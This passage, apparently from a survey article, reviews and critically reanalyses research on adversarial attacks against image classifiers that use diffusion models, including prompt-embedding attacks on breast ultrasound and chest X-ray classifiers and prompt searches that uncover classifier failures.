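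Other researchers avoid using a generator. Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, paste ImageNet objects onto real scenes, textures and plain colours, and include human judgements of image quality. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, uses COCO photographs and has the tightest controls. The new backgrounds contain no annotated objects, and the classifier chooses among eight animals and vehicles, so "sea" or "building" can't be a correct answer. Li also pastes each object back onto its own background, which leaves the scene unchanged, and excludes any classifier whose number of correct answers then changes by more than 8 in 800. On the photographs used for the main result, this excluded 6 of the 20 classifiers held back for the evaluation.

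For the other 14, average accuracy was 50.3% with randomly paired objects and backgrounds and 43.7% with the pairing that had been hardest for 20 different classifiers. Real backgrounds can therefore mislead classifiers without a diffusion model. The effect depends heavily on the object. Among the 20 classifiers used to select the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but accuracy on dogs never changed by more than about 2 points. Less plausible backgrounds don't always reduce accuracy more. Accuracy on cars fell by 12 points on clouds and 19 on grass, where cars are much more common.

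Later work with ObjectCompose has mostly used its plain backgrounds. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the original study, tested sixteen classifiers on them, including state space models, which read an image's patches in sequence. On colour backgrounds, the smallest transformer, ViT-T, scored 67.3%, while the other fifteen classifiers scored between 84.2% and 91.4%. The original study concludes that convolutional networks handle new backgrounds better than transformers, but ViT-T accounts for much of that difference. Without it, the three remaining transformers in the original comparison average 85.2% on colour backgrounds, and the three convolutional networks average 86.9%.

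## Prompt2Perturb and a chest X-ray attack: optimising the prompt's embedding

*ObjectCompose* searches over both the text embedding and the latent. Other attacks search only on the text side of the generator. Two of them target medical classifiers, one for breast ultrasound images and one for chest X-rays. They steer a diffusion model through its text input in the hope that it will make only changes that look natural to a doctor. A clinician checked this in the chest X-ray study, and in the test with many diseases the clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the images.

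### Why search vectors instead of words

An attack can use gradients to adjust the numbers that represent a prompt's words, but not to pick the next word to try. The program produces these numbers in two stages. It first looks up each token, a word or piece of a word, in a fixed table to get a list of numbers called a token embedding. The text encoder then combines the token embeddings into the text embedding.

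An attacker can adjust one token's embedding, the finished text embedding, or the text encoder's weights. In each case the written prompt stays the same, as the instruction does in Instruct2Attack, but the diffusion model may receive an embedding that no sentence would have produced.

### When the optimised word names another object

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes DiffAttack, which inverts a photograph and optimises its latent. In an appendix, the paper tries optimising the text embedding instead. This version inverts the photograph using the classifier's most likely label as the caption. It then replaces the caption with the second most likely label and optimises the new caption's embedding until the classifier gives that label.

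Suppose the photograph shows a terrier and the classifier's second guess is another breed. The diffusion model receives a request for that other breed, and the attack succeeds if the classifier then predicts it. If the edit fully changed the dog into the other breed, the classifier's correct answer would still count as an error. Chen and colleagues expected the swap to change what the object is.

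They attacked Inception-v3 and tried the resulting images on ten other classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images | Inception-v3 | Average of ten other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 80.5 | 90.2 | 57.8 |
| Text embedding optimised | 13.4 | 80.1 | 58.8 |
| Latent optimised | 13.9 | 65.4 | 62.3 |

(The 90.2% is the mean of the ten published scores. The paper's own figure of 89.4% includes Inception-v3.)

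Both searches fool Inception-v3 equally well, but the text version lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by only 10 points, compared with 25 for the latent version. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to text being "more high-level" and giving little control over local areas of the picture. This seems to conflict with their argument elsewhere in the paper that large-scale, meaningful changes help an attack to transfer. If the edits had really turned terriers into other breeds, other good classifiers should have changed their labels too.

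The poor transfer suggests instead that most objects survived and that the search exploited peculiarities of Inception-v3. One of the ten, ConvNeXt, still gave the original label to 91.3% of the images. If ConvNeXt rarely predicts an object that isn't there, at most about 9% of the images no longer showed the labelled object, and Inception-v3's accuracy on the rest was no higher than 15%. The attack starts from a partly noised photograph and penalises changes to the picture's self-attention maps, which may also have helped preserve the objects.

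Without such restraints, a single vector can keep the object named in the prompt out of the picture. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, attack the generator instead of the classifier. Their system, SAGE, appends an invented token to a prompt, as in "A photo of a cat [x]", starts its embedding at zero and optimises it until the pictures no longer show a cat. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, human checks confirmed that 87.5% of these searches succeeded, meaning that at least 80% of new pictures generated with the token failed to show the object.

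One such token made the prompt "A photo of a cat" produce cars every time. Yet the altered prompt's CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) was still higher than its similarity to "A photo of a car" (0.546). A high similarity between the old and new text embeddings therefore doesn't guarantee that the generated image still shows the original object.

SAGE uses a classifier to check whether the cat is missing, but a low score for "cat" may mean either that the picture shows no cat or that the classifier missed it. This is the reverse of the problem that attacks on classifiers have. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues found that the second explanation held for most of the low-scoring pictures, so they combined several models: a vision transformer, an object detector, a classifier known for handling corrupted images well, and a classifier that they trained on outlines alone. The search must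 lower the combined score, so a texture that misleads one model is less likely to be enough.

In a test of 40 searches, people confirmed 77.5% of the apparent generator failures with the outline classifier and 32.5% without it. For the final check, three people scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. Most attacks in this literature search against a single ordinary classifier, without any of these protections.

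SAGE can also search for prompts made of real words. A language model proposes at least 100 possible next words, and the program optimises an embedding while keeping it near one of them, then adds the nearest word to the prompt. This search is less powerful. Human checks confirmed 59.8% of the searches, even though a prompt now needed to fail in only 10% of its pictures. But readable prompts can give clues to why a model fails, which optimised vectors can't. With "A photo of a cat fighting fish", 97% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 contained no cat, perhaps because a fighting fish is a kind of fish.

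### Keeping the embedding near its word

A simple safeguard is to penalise the search for moving the embedding far from the original word. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, start from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" and optimise only the embedding of "cat". They minimise

L + λ · R

where L rewards a wrong answer from the classifier, R is the distance between the new and old embeddings of "cat", and λ sets the weight of that distance. In 200 runs across ten ImageNet categories, the search fooled ResNet-50 in 43.5%. Optimising the finished text embedding worked in 20% of runs and optimising the latent in only 10%, so the token was the easiest place to search in this set-up. This doesn't agree with DiffAttack or ObjectCompose, where the latent worked at least about as well against the attacked classifier, but those attacks begin from photographs.

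To support the idea that small changes preserve the label, Lin and colleagues moved the embedding by increasing amounts in a random direction and found that the object stayed recognisable while the distance was small. But an attack searches for the direction that most affects the classifier, and replacing the cat is one way to affect it. Lin and colleagues add that λ can often be 0 when the search is short, which leaves the number of steps as the only safeguard.

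In *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) let the same search run longer and found that its images gradually drifted away from their class. To prevent this, they optimise the embedding first and then add optimised noise to the pixels, limiting the change to each pixel. This raised the misclassification rate to 79%. The second stage is an ordinary noise attack, so the improvement is not evidence that embeddings are a good way to find a classifier's weaknesses.

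### Prompt2Perturb on breast ultrasound

*Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to breast ultrasound classifiers, which decide whether an image shows a benign tumour, a malignant one or, in one dataset, none. The prompt is "ultrasound image of benign tumor in breast", or the equivalent for the other labels. The diffusion model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no extra training on ultrasound images. The paper describes the method as updating text embeddings, but the published algorithm trains the whole text encoder separately for each image, which changes the prompt's embedding while its wording stays the same.

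Each of the 500 rounds has three steps.

1. The program encodes the ultrasound image and adds random noise w at a level t chosen between 0 and 50. Stable Diffusion's levels run to 1,000, so the latent is still mostly picture.
2. The diffusion model predicts the noise from the noisy latent and the prompt, and the program removes all of it at once.
3. The program decodes the result and runs the classifier on it. The gradient of the classifier's error then updates the text encoder.

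The standard formula for adding noise shows how much room this leaves for change. If z_0 is the latent of the original image, z̃ the latent after step 2 and e the predicted noise, then

z̃ − z_0 = √((1 − α_t)/α_t) · (w − e)

A perfect prediction would return the original latent, so the text encoder can alter the image only by making the prediction worse. The factor multiplying the prediction error is small because α_t is close to 1 when t is small. The image therefore stays similar to its source whatever the prompt contains.

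These low noise levels come early when noise is added and last when it is removed. Medghalchi and colleagues chose them partly for speed. On one dataset, a maximum level of 20 gave a success rate of 83% and took 98 seconds per image, while 50 gave 97% in 178 seconds. A maximum of 100 took 280 seconds and didn't increase the success rate. The researchers also point out that the steps at these low levels determine edges and fine texture, which vary in real ultrasound with the frequency and angle of the probe.

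That is a reasonable argument for testing texture changes, but it weakens the claim that clinical language guides the attack. The paper notes that the diffusion model's training loss at these steps hardly depends on the prompt, and that "benign" isn't in the text encoder's vocabulary, so the encoder has to assemble it from pieces. The attack is therefore unlikely to be editing the features that make a tumour look benign, since the model has learned little about the word and the prompt has little effect at these steps.

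The tests used three datasets, BUSI (780 images), BUS-BRA (1,875) and UDIAT (163). The main comparison was with Diff-PGD, which combines a noise attack with a diffusion model to make the results more realistic. The table gives the success rate on images the classifier originally got right, and the average LPIPS and the FID of the images that fooled it.

| Dataset and classifier | Success, P2P | Success, Diff-PGD | LPIPS, P2P | LPIPS, Diff-PGD | FID, P2P | FID, Diff-PGD |
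|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI, DenseNet121 | 98% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 45.8 | 111.0 |
| BUSI, ResNet34 | 97% | 100% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 43.0 | 117.5 |
| BUSI, SqueezeNet1.1 | 96% | 74% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 47.6 | 79.5 |
| BUS-BRA, DenseNet121 | 94% | 100% | 0.12 | 0.29 | 38.0 | 90.5 |
| BUS-BRA, ResNet34 | 93% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.29 | 44.1 | 100.2 |
| BUS-BRA, SqueezeNet1.1 | 74% | 75% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 58.6 | 89.5 |
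| UDIAT, DenseNet121 | 86% | 100% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 27.2 | 81.3 |
| UDIAT, ResNet34 | 97% | 100% | 0.15 | 0.31 | 20.3 | 80.9 |
| UDIAT, SqueezeNet1.1 | 76% | 77% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 23.5 | 32.5 |

Prompt2Perturb has the lower LPIPS and FID in all nine comparisons, but the higher success rate in only one. Its advantage is that its images look more like the originals. The FID values are unreliable, especially for UDIAT, where the program has to estimate the spread of thousands of features from fewer than 163 images.

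The paper's ordinary noise attacks are suspiciously weak. PGD, which takes 200 small steps guided by the gradient, succeeded in only 16% to 57% of cases, while FGSM, which takes a single larger step, succeeded in 49% to 98%. Undefended classifiers usually fail almost completely under repeated gradient steps, as they did in the Instruct2Attack study, so the PGD set-up was probably faulty. The comparison with Diff-PGD is more informative.

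None of the tables includes the obvious control of passing each image through the same process with the original text encoder. Stable Diffusion was trained to encode and decode ordinary pictures, so its decoder may alter the speckle of an ultrasound image enough to cause some errors by itself. The program also draws new noise in every round and keeps the image closest to the original, so it selects among noise draws as well as optimising the encoder.

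The loss has a second term, which penalises wrong noise predictions and should help preserve the image. But the classifier's error is weighted so heavily that this term can hardly matter. Removing it changed the success rate from 97% to 96% and left LPIPS at 0.12. Medghalchi and colleagues do, however, show one example where the term seems to reduce streaks.

Prompt2Perturb describes its attacked images as clinically natural but reports no reading by a radiologist. LPIPS can't replace a radiologist's reading, because a slight change to a tumour's edge may matter a great deal to a doctor. The labels in BUS-BRA come from biopsies, and editing an image can't change a biopsy result, so the relevant test for these images is whether a radiologist would still draw the same conclusion from them.

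### The same method on chest X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) extends Prompt2Perturb to classifiers that detect many diseases at once. The prompt is "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a placeholder token with no meaning of its own. The attack trains the text encoder and keeps Stable Diffusion and the classifier fixed. As in Prompt2Perturb, it adds noise to the X-ray's latent and removes the noise in one step. It needs only images and disease labels, not the written reports that some other medical attacks require.

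In the simpler test, the classifier detects atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and the search tries to flip its prediction from present to absent or the reverse. The harder test covers 15 labels. The search increases the classifier's total error while penalising changes to the image, as measured by another network, VGG19. An attack succeeds if the classifier misses every disease in the original label, regardless of its other predictions. Among successful images, the program keeps the one closest to the original X-ray.

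Pal and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a classifier that always scores the diseased image lower gets 0. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table searches for a small change to the pixels that causes an error.

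| Task and classifier | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Text-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
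| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The text-guided attack does the most damage in every row. It also produces the images most similar to the originals, with an average LPIPS of 0.167, compared with 0.240 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.608 for PGD. Its FID is 51.2, compared with 62.6 for Carlini–Wagner.

But here too the noise attacks look much weaker than they should be. PGD hardly affects ResNet's detection of atelectasis, and in three of the six rows it does less damage than single-step FGSM. A strong attack with access to the gradients should push AUROC close to 0 by making the classifier score images with the disease lower than images without it. The table is therefore poor evidence that searching through text is more powerful than searching the pixels.

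The AUROCs for atelectasis also imply that the text-guided attack often failed. By the study's criterion, an attack succeeds if an image with atelectasis scores at most 0.5 or an image without it scores above 0.5. If every attack had succeeded, every image without atelectasis would have outscored every image with it, and AUROC would be exactly 0. The reported AUROCs were 0.389 to 0.565, so some attacks must have failed, but the paper gives no success rate.

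Individual examples are more persuasive. After the attack, the classifier labeled one "No Finding" X-ray as "Cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart. Doctors judge heart size largely from the heart's outline, which Pal and colleagues say the attack preserved. If so, the classifier clearly made an error. It also labeled an X-ray with an effusion, a collection of fluid around the lung, as "Emphysema" after the attack.

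### Defences

Pal and colleagues tried smoothing the images, compressing them as JPEGs and retraining the classifier on attacked images. The scores without a defence match EfficientNet's in the test with many diseases, so the table below appears to cover only that classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.799 on unaltered images.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Text-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
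| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Training with 50% attacked images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Training with 75% attacked images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Smoothing and compression helped just as little against attacks made of noise as against the text-guided attack. Smoothing raised AUROC by 0.014 for the text-guided attack and by 0.004 to 0.016 for the others. The table therefore doesn't support their interpretation of the small gains as a sign that the text-guided attack doesn't depend on fine noise.

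Retraining helped more. With 75% attacked images, AUROC rose by 0.092 under the text-guided attack, about as much as under Carlini–Wagner and more than under FGSM. The text-guided attack remains the hardest to defend against, mainly because AUROC under it was lowest to begin with. No defence brings AUROC near 0.799, and scores on unaltered images would be needed to show how much performance the retrained classifier lost on them.

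### What the clinician's readings can support

A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images in the atelectasis test and for 73.8% in the test with many diseases. The results section includes only the first figure, with the conclusion that the attack rarely caused a clinically meaningful change. The second figure appears only in the abstract. It means that the interpretation changed for 26.2% of the images, which is not rare, and this was on the harder task, the study's main advance over Prompt2Perturb.

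The most worrying explanation is that the attack altered the visible signs of disease. If it removed the haze that indicates fluid, a classifier that no longer detects fluid is correct for the new image, and scoring it against the old label would wrongly count its answer as an error.

But the clinician's task was also harder. If an X-ray has several findings and the interpretation counts as unchanged only when all of them are, agreement will fall even if the images are no worse. With seven independent findings, each unchanged 95.9% of the time, the whole reading would stay the same in only about 75% of cases. The paper doesn't explain how it counted partly changed readings, so a strict count could account for almost the entire gap between the two percentages.

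A clinician who reads the same unaltered X-ray twice, some weeks apart, may also notice a faint shadow only once. Some of the 26.2% may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. Repeat readings of unaltered images would show how often clinicians change their readings anyway, and only changes beyond that rate would count against the attack.

Even if every changed reading reflects a real change in the image, a rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole result. Let A be a classifier's AUROC on unaltered images. Suppose the attack makes a share q of the diseased images look healthy and the same share of healthy images look diseased, and the classifier responds correctly to what each image now shows. Take a pair consisting of one image labeled diseased and one labeled healthy. If neither has changed, the classifier ranks them as the labels require with probability A. If one has changed,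 both look alike and the probability is ½. If both have changed, it is 1 − A. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives

AUROC = (1 − q)² · A + 2q(1 − q) · ½ + q² · (1 − A) = q + (1 − 2q) · A

The table applies this formula to the test with many diseases, with q at 26.2%.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Expected from changed images alone | Measured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.658 | 0.488 |
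| ResNet | 0.781 | 0.634 | 0.453 |
| EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.642 | 0.444 |

Images whose reading changed would explain about half of each drop. This is probably an overestimate, since the calculation assumes that any changed reading is reversed for every disease, while a real change may affect only one finding. For atelectasis, with q at 4.1%, DenseNet's expected score is 0.769, far above the measured 0.389. So the classifiers seem to make many errors on X-rays that a clinician reads the same way as before.

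The estimate is uncertain because Pal and colleagues refer to a single clinician and don't say how many images were assessed. The smallest number of images that could produce 73.8% is 42, with 31 readings unchanged. With 42 images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 85%, and with 420, from about 70% to 78%. Even at 59%, the formula gives DenseNet an expected score of about 0.56, so the conclusion that changed images don't explain everything would still hold.

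Relying on one reader would remain a problem even with more images, because another clinician might be more sensitive to subtle changes or more likely to treat them as poor image quality. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this and call for several radiologists with different levels of experience and a measure of how well they agree. It would also help to know whether the clinician saw only images that had fooled the classifier. Images on which the attack failed may have changed very little, and including them would raise the share of unchanged readings without showing anything about the successful attacks.

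An unchanged reading also doesn't guarantee a correct label. The clinician may have disagreed with the dataset's label both before and after the attack. The reading would then count as unchanged, even though the classifier's new answer might be closer to the clinician's view than its old one.

Even when an image keeps its clinical content, the cause of the classifier's error is uncertain because, as with Prompt2Perturb, the results include no X-rays reconstructed with the original text encoder. Neither medical study tests whether images made against one classifier fool another, which matters because a real attacker would seldom have access to the internals of a hospital's classifier. DiffAttack's results with text embeddings suggest that such images might not fool other classifiers.

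### CoRPA: editing the findings in words

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) keeps the text readable. It edits the clinical findings in a chest X-ray's written report, then gives the edited report to a version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays. The model generates a new X-ray instead of editing the original, and the classifier doesn't influence the changes. A radiologist with more than 15 years of experience helped define 17 findings that indicate six labels, including "Healthy".

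Some edits replace one sign of a disease with another sign of the same disease, so the correct label stays the same. For example, an edit may replace a report's mention of fluid around the lung with the "meniscus sign", the curved upper edge that such fluid can show on an X-ray. Seven classifiers got an average of 47.3% of these images wrong. Other edits add a sign of a second disease, and the classifier must then rank the old and new labels as its top two. The average failure rate on these images was 88.2%, and the overall rate was 80.1%.

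These percentages can't be read entirely as classifier failures. A healthy X-ray has no second sign of health to substitute, so all four edits of a healthy report add a disease. The scoring rule still counts the classifier as fooled unless "Healthy" is among its top two labels. If an edit adds pneumonia, a classifier that correctly ranks pneumonia first and puts another lung disease second would count as fooled. Edits of healthy reports make up 6,480 of the 14,360 generated images, or 45%.

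The 47.3% is more meaningful because the right answer doesn't change, but Rafferty and colleagues don't report a baseline failure rate for X-rays generated from unedited reports. Their classifiers were also far from perfect on real X-rays, and some generated images may lack the sign that the report describes. The radiologist needed less than an hour to define the findings, but they don't report having an expert read the images made from them.

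## Natural-language-induced images and InSUR: starting from a sentence instead of a photograph

CoRPA generates its X-rays from edited reports, so it has no original image to compare them with. Several attacks on ordinary classifiers also generate images from text alone. Someone writes a sentence such as "a photo of a cat", a text-to-image model generates the picture, and "cat" is treated as the correct label. When an attack starts from a photograph, a person has already labeled the object, and comparing the two images shows what changed. Without a photograph, the label comes only from the prompt, so no one has confirmed that the picture matches it, and there is no original to show what the attack altered.

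Image generators often fail to produce the requested object. In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from ImageNet's label names without any attack, and ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 40% of the pictures. Some names are ambiguous. In ImageNet, a "black widow" is a spider and a "drake" is a male duck, but the generator may produce something else for either name. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues kept only the 466 names for which ResNet-50 recognised a test picture, accuracy rose to 72%. If every wrong answer counted as a successful attack, an attack that did nothing would still score 28% on these labels.

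### Testing words in combination

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, looked for failures by filling in a template: "{viewpoint} view of {size} {color} minivan in front of {weather} {background}". Their method, PromptAttack, tries 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, chosen so that any three values from different slots, such as "rear", "orange" and "snowy", occur together at least once. Stable Diffusion generates 16 pictures for each prompt, and PromptAttack ranks the prompts by the median probability that the classifier gives to the right label, or to a particular wrong one. The median limits the effect of a few bad pictures on the ranking.

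One of the worst prompts was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16 labelled 25% of these pictures "snowplow", and ViT-B/16 did so for 300 out of 1,000. Changing only the colour, the viewpoint or the background didn't mislead ViT-B/16, so editing one attribute at a time, as LANCE does, would have missed this failure. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and in front of snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the absence of a plow.

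They acknowledge that without a human judge, PromptAttack can't reliably distinguish a classifier's error from a picture that doesn't show a minivan. But ConvNeXt-B labeled only 1% of the same pictures "snowplow", which suggests that most of them do show a minivan. They also found 16 real photographs that matched the prompt in a large web collection and filtered them by hand. ResNet-50 and VGG16 labeled eight of these "snowplow", and ConvNeXt-B labeled six. The failure therefore also occurs on real photographs, and for ConvNeXt-B it seems to be far more common there, much as *CNS-Bench* found generated snow easier than real snow.

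### A genetic search over the prompt

PromptAttack fixes its list of prompts in advance and uses the classifier's answers only to rank them, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the answers to choose the next prompts. Their pictures come mainly from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose internals they can't access, so they can't use gradient searches like Prompt2Perturb's. The prompt template has slots for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The animal's name stays fixed, and the prompt also specifies that the animal should face forward and fill most of the scene.

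The search is a genetic algorithm, which breeds new prompts from the more successful old ones.

1. It starts with 20 prompts per animal, filled with random words.
2. Midjourney generates pictures from each prompt, and the classifier labels them.
3. Each prompt receives a score (below). Prompts with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and a new prompt takes each word from one of its two parents. Each word also has a 1% chance of changing at random.
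4. The program picks two words at random from the lowest-scoring prompt and deletes them from the vocabulary.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 for eight generations. Deleting words reduced queries from 201 to 127 in one test, which matters when each DALL·E 3 picture costs 12 cents.

The constraint on meaning is part of the score:

score = share of pictures misclassified + 0.1 · CLIP similarity

where the similarity compares the picture with a text such as "a photo of a cat". The similarity can't exceed 1, so this term adds at most 0.1. If the search scores each prompt on eight pictures, as the final test does, fooling the classifier on one more picture adds 0.125. The constraint would then mostly decide between prompts that are equally good at fooling the classifier.

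The table gives the percentage of pictures that ResNet-101 misclassified, first as trained on ImageNet and then after further training on photographs of the ten animals.

| Prompts | Trained on ImageNet | Further trained on ten animals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, naming only the animal | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Random words in the template | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Genetic search | 84.7 | 85.7 |

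Even random words raise the error rate by about 30 points, far more than "make it in snow" did in the Instruct2Attack ablation. But these prompts change up to seven things at once, and the combinations can be bizarre. PromptAttack chooses prompts by combinatorial testing, which does little better than random selection because it is designed to cover the vocabulary evenly.

Some words were common in the prompts that worked best: "green" (61.0%), "stretching" (53.3%), "two" (50.5%), "foggy" (46.3%), "wearing clothes" (38.1%), "humid" (35.5%) and "wearing a pair of glasses" (35.5%). These figures come from 198 misclassified pictures, or only about 25 prompts if each supplied eight. Deleting words at random also leaves fewer alternatives, and a genetic search can keep a harmless word because it shares a prompt with a harmful one. "Humid" may have spread this way, since humidity is hard to see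 in a picture.

Other tests support the list as a whole. Zhu and colleagues wrote 12 new prompts using the common words, such as "an image of dog wearing clothes on a foggy day", and ResNet-101 misclassified 72.9% of the 48 resulting pictures. Prompts found with Midjourney also worked in other generators, fooling the classifier on 93% of Midjourney's pictures, 73% of Stable Diffusion's and 63% of DALL·E 3's, so the errors don't depend on one generator's artefacts.

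Real photographs provide the best evidence that some of the words describe genuine weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day", and ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of the 50 results, compared with 14% for phrases with random words. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, although a horse in thick fog may be hard for anyone to recognise. Instruct2Attack could not show that snow was a genuine weakness. The search for phrases finds unnatural conditions just as readily, such as a green dog in glasses, which few people will ever photograph. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that handle both images and text, uses the same search and gives "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" as an example.

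### What ten volunteers saw

To test the CLIP term, Zhu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate from 1 to 10 how clearly pictures showed the intended animal. Fifty adversarial pictures from searches with the term averaged 8.1, and fifty from searches without it averaged 3.3. So a search that only rewards errors tends to find words that make the animal disappear or become unrecognisable. The improvement is surprisingly large for a term with so little weight in the score.

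An average rating of 8.1 is encouraging, but it doesn't establish label consistency. Every animal may have been fairly clear, or most may have been perfect and a few missing. The searches in this test also stopped once they had fooled the classifier on 70% of pictures, so the average may be lower for the more successful prompts in the table.

The a/v bound shows how many labels would have to be wrong to explain the entire drop in accuracy. ResNet-101 recognised 95.9% of the plain pictures and 15.3% of those from the genetic search. Missing animals could explain that entire drop only if at most 16% of the search pictures still showed the right animal, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings. For random words the threshold is 66%, and nobody rated those pictures, so the 30-point effect of random words is less certain than the much larger effect of the search.

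### The same search over edit instructions

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, bring this kind of search back to photographs. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) searches over the words of an edit instruction, with the classifier's answers as feedback. Gemma 4, a model that reads images and text, looks at the photograph and proposes three instructions: one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for the object's material or colour. FLUX.2, an instruction-guided editor, carries them out. Each result gets the score

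margin = highest probability of a wrong label − probability of the right label

which is above zero when the classifier errs. Gemma then sees which instruction scored highest and proposes more specific versions of it. ASA also joins instructions with "and", keeping an addition only if it raises the margin. It may query the classifier at most 100 times per photograph.

ASA fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of 1,000 photographs, Swin-B on 89.3% and MambaVision, the most resistant of eight classifiers, on 77.9%. Successful attacks took an average of 6 to 14 queries.

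Song and colleagues anticipated the teddy-bear problem. They don't count a success if an instruction names another ImageNet category and the classifier predicts that category. Up to 6.5% of the instructions named another category. Both this rule and LANCE's word filter check the text, so neither covers objects that the editor adds unasked. Gemma also compares the edited image with the photograph and rejects it if the main object has changed or the edit looks implausible. If Gemma sometimes fails to notice that the main object has changed, the final set will contain more such images than a random sample of edits, because the search sends it only images that have already fooled the classifier.

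MambaVision still recognised the intended object in 63.3% of the images made to fool Swin-B, which suggests that most of the images do show it. Swin-B's accuracy on all the images was 10.7%. If MambaVision rarely predicts an object that isn't there, Swin-B's accuracy on the valid images was at most 10.7/63.3, or about 17%.

The words themselves may not have caused the errors. FLUX.2 always started from the same random seed, so the search may have found wordings that happen to spoil one photograph with one seed. Song and colleagues tested this by applying the successful instructions, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the classifier used to find the instructions. The last column is for a version of the search that omits the three kinds of edit, the feedback on earlier attempts and the joining of instructions.

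| Classifier | Original photographs | Other photographs | Other photographs, simplified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 89.3 | 36.7 | 27.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2 | 34.6 | 25.7 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9 | 39.4 | 24.4 |

More than half of the effect disappears on new photographs, so much of the success on the original photographs seems to depend on the particular image. The second column also appears to include errors that the classifier would have made without any edit. In the earlier studies Swin-B got about 18% of unaltered ImageNet photographs wrong, which would be half of its 36.7%. Instructions found against Swin-B worked better on ResNet-50, at 49.5%, than on Swin-B itself. This would make sense if the instructions describe scenes that are somewhat harder for any classifier, and weaker classifiers make more errors to begin with. The full search still beats the simplified one by 9 to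 15 points, so some of what it learns is in the wording of the instructions.

### VENOM: steering an unfinished picture

The remaining attacks leave the sentence alone and change the latent while the picture takes shape. VENOM takes a prompt and a wrong label that the classifier should give. After each denoising step it decodes the unfinished picture and computes the gradient g that would make the wrong label more likely. It then updates a running average v and adds it to the latent z:

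v ← 0.5 · v + 0.5 · g, then z ← z + s · v

where s sets the strength. The averaging, called momentum, smooths out sudden changes of direction. VENOM switches the steering off once the classifier gives the wrong label, and on again if a later step undoes the error. The switching greatly improved the pictures, lowering FID from 32.5 to 14.5.

VENOM fooled ResNet-50, whose gradients it used, on 99.2% of pictures. The same pictures fooled a vision transformer on only 35.0%, and some of those errors must come from the generator, given how many plain pictures ResNet-50 got wrong. SD-NAE, which optimises the embedding of one word, transferred better, at 50.9%. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues argue that such results are misleading because nearly half of SD-NAE's pictures no longer show the right object, so a classifier that correctly identifies what they do show is counted as fooled.

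This objection also applies to the transfer results of Zhu and colleagues. The pictures they made to fool ResNet also fooled eleven other classifiers 86% to 92% of the time. That could reflect a weakness all twelve share, but none of the eleven recognised more than 14% of the animals, so their answers can't confirm that the animals were there.

### InSUR: looking ahead to the finished picture

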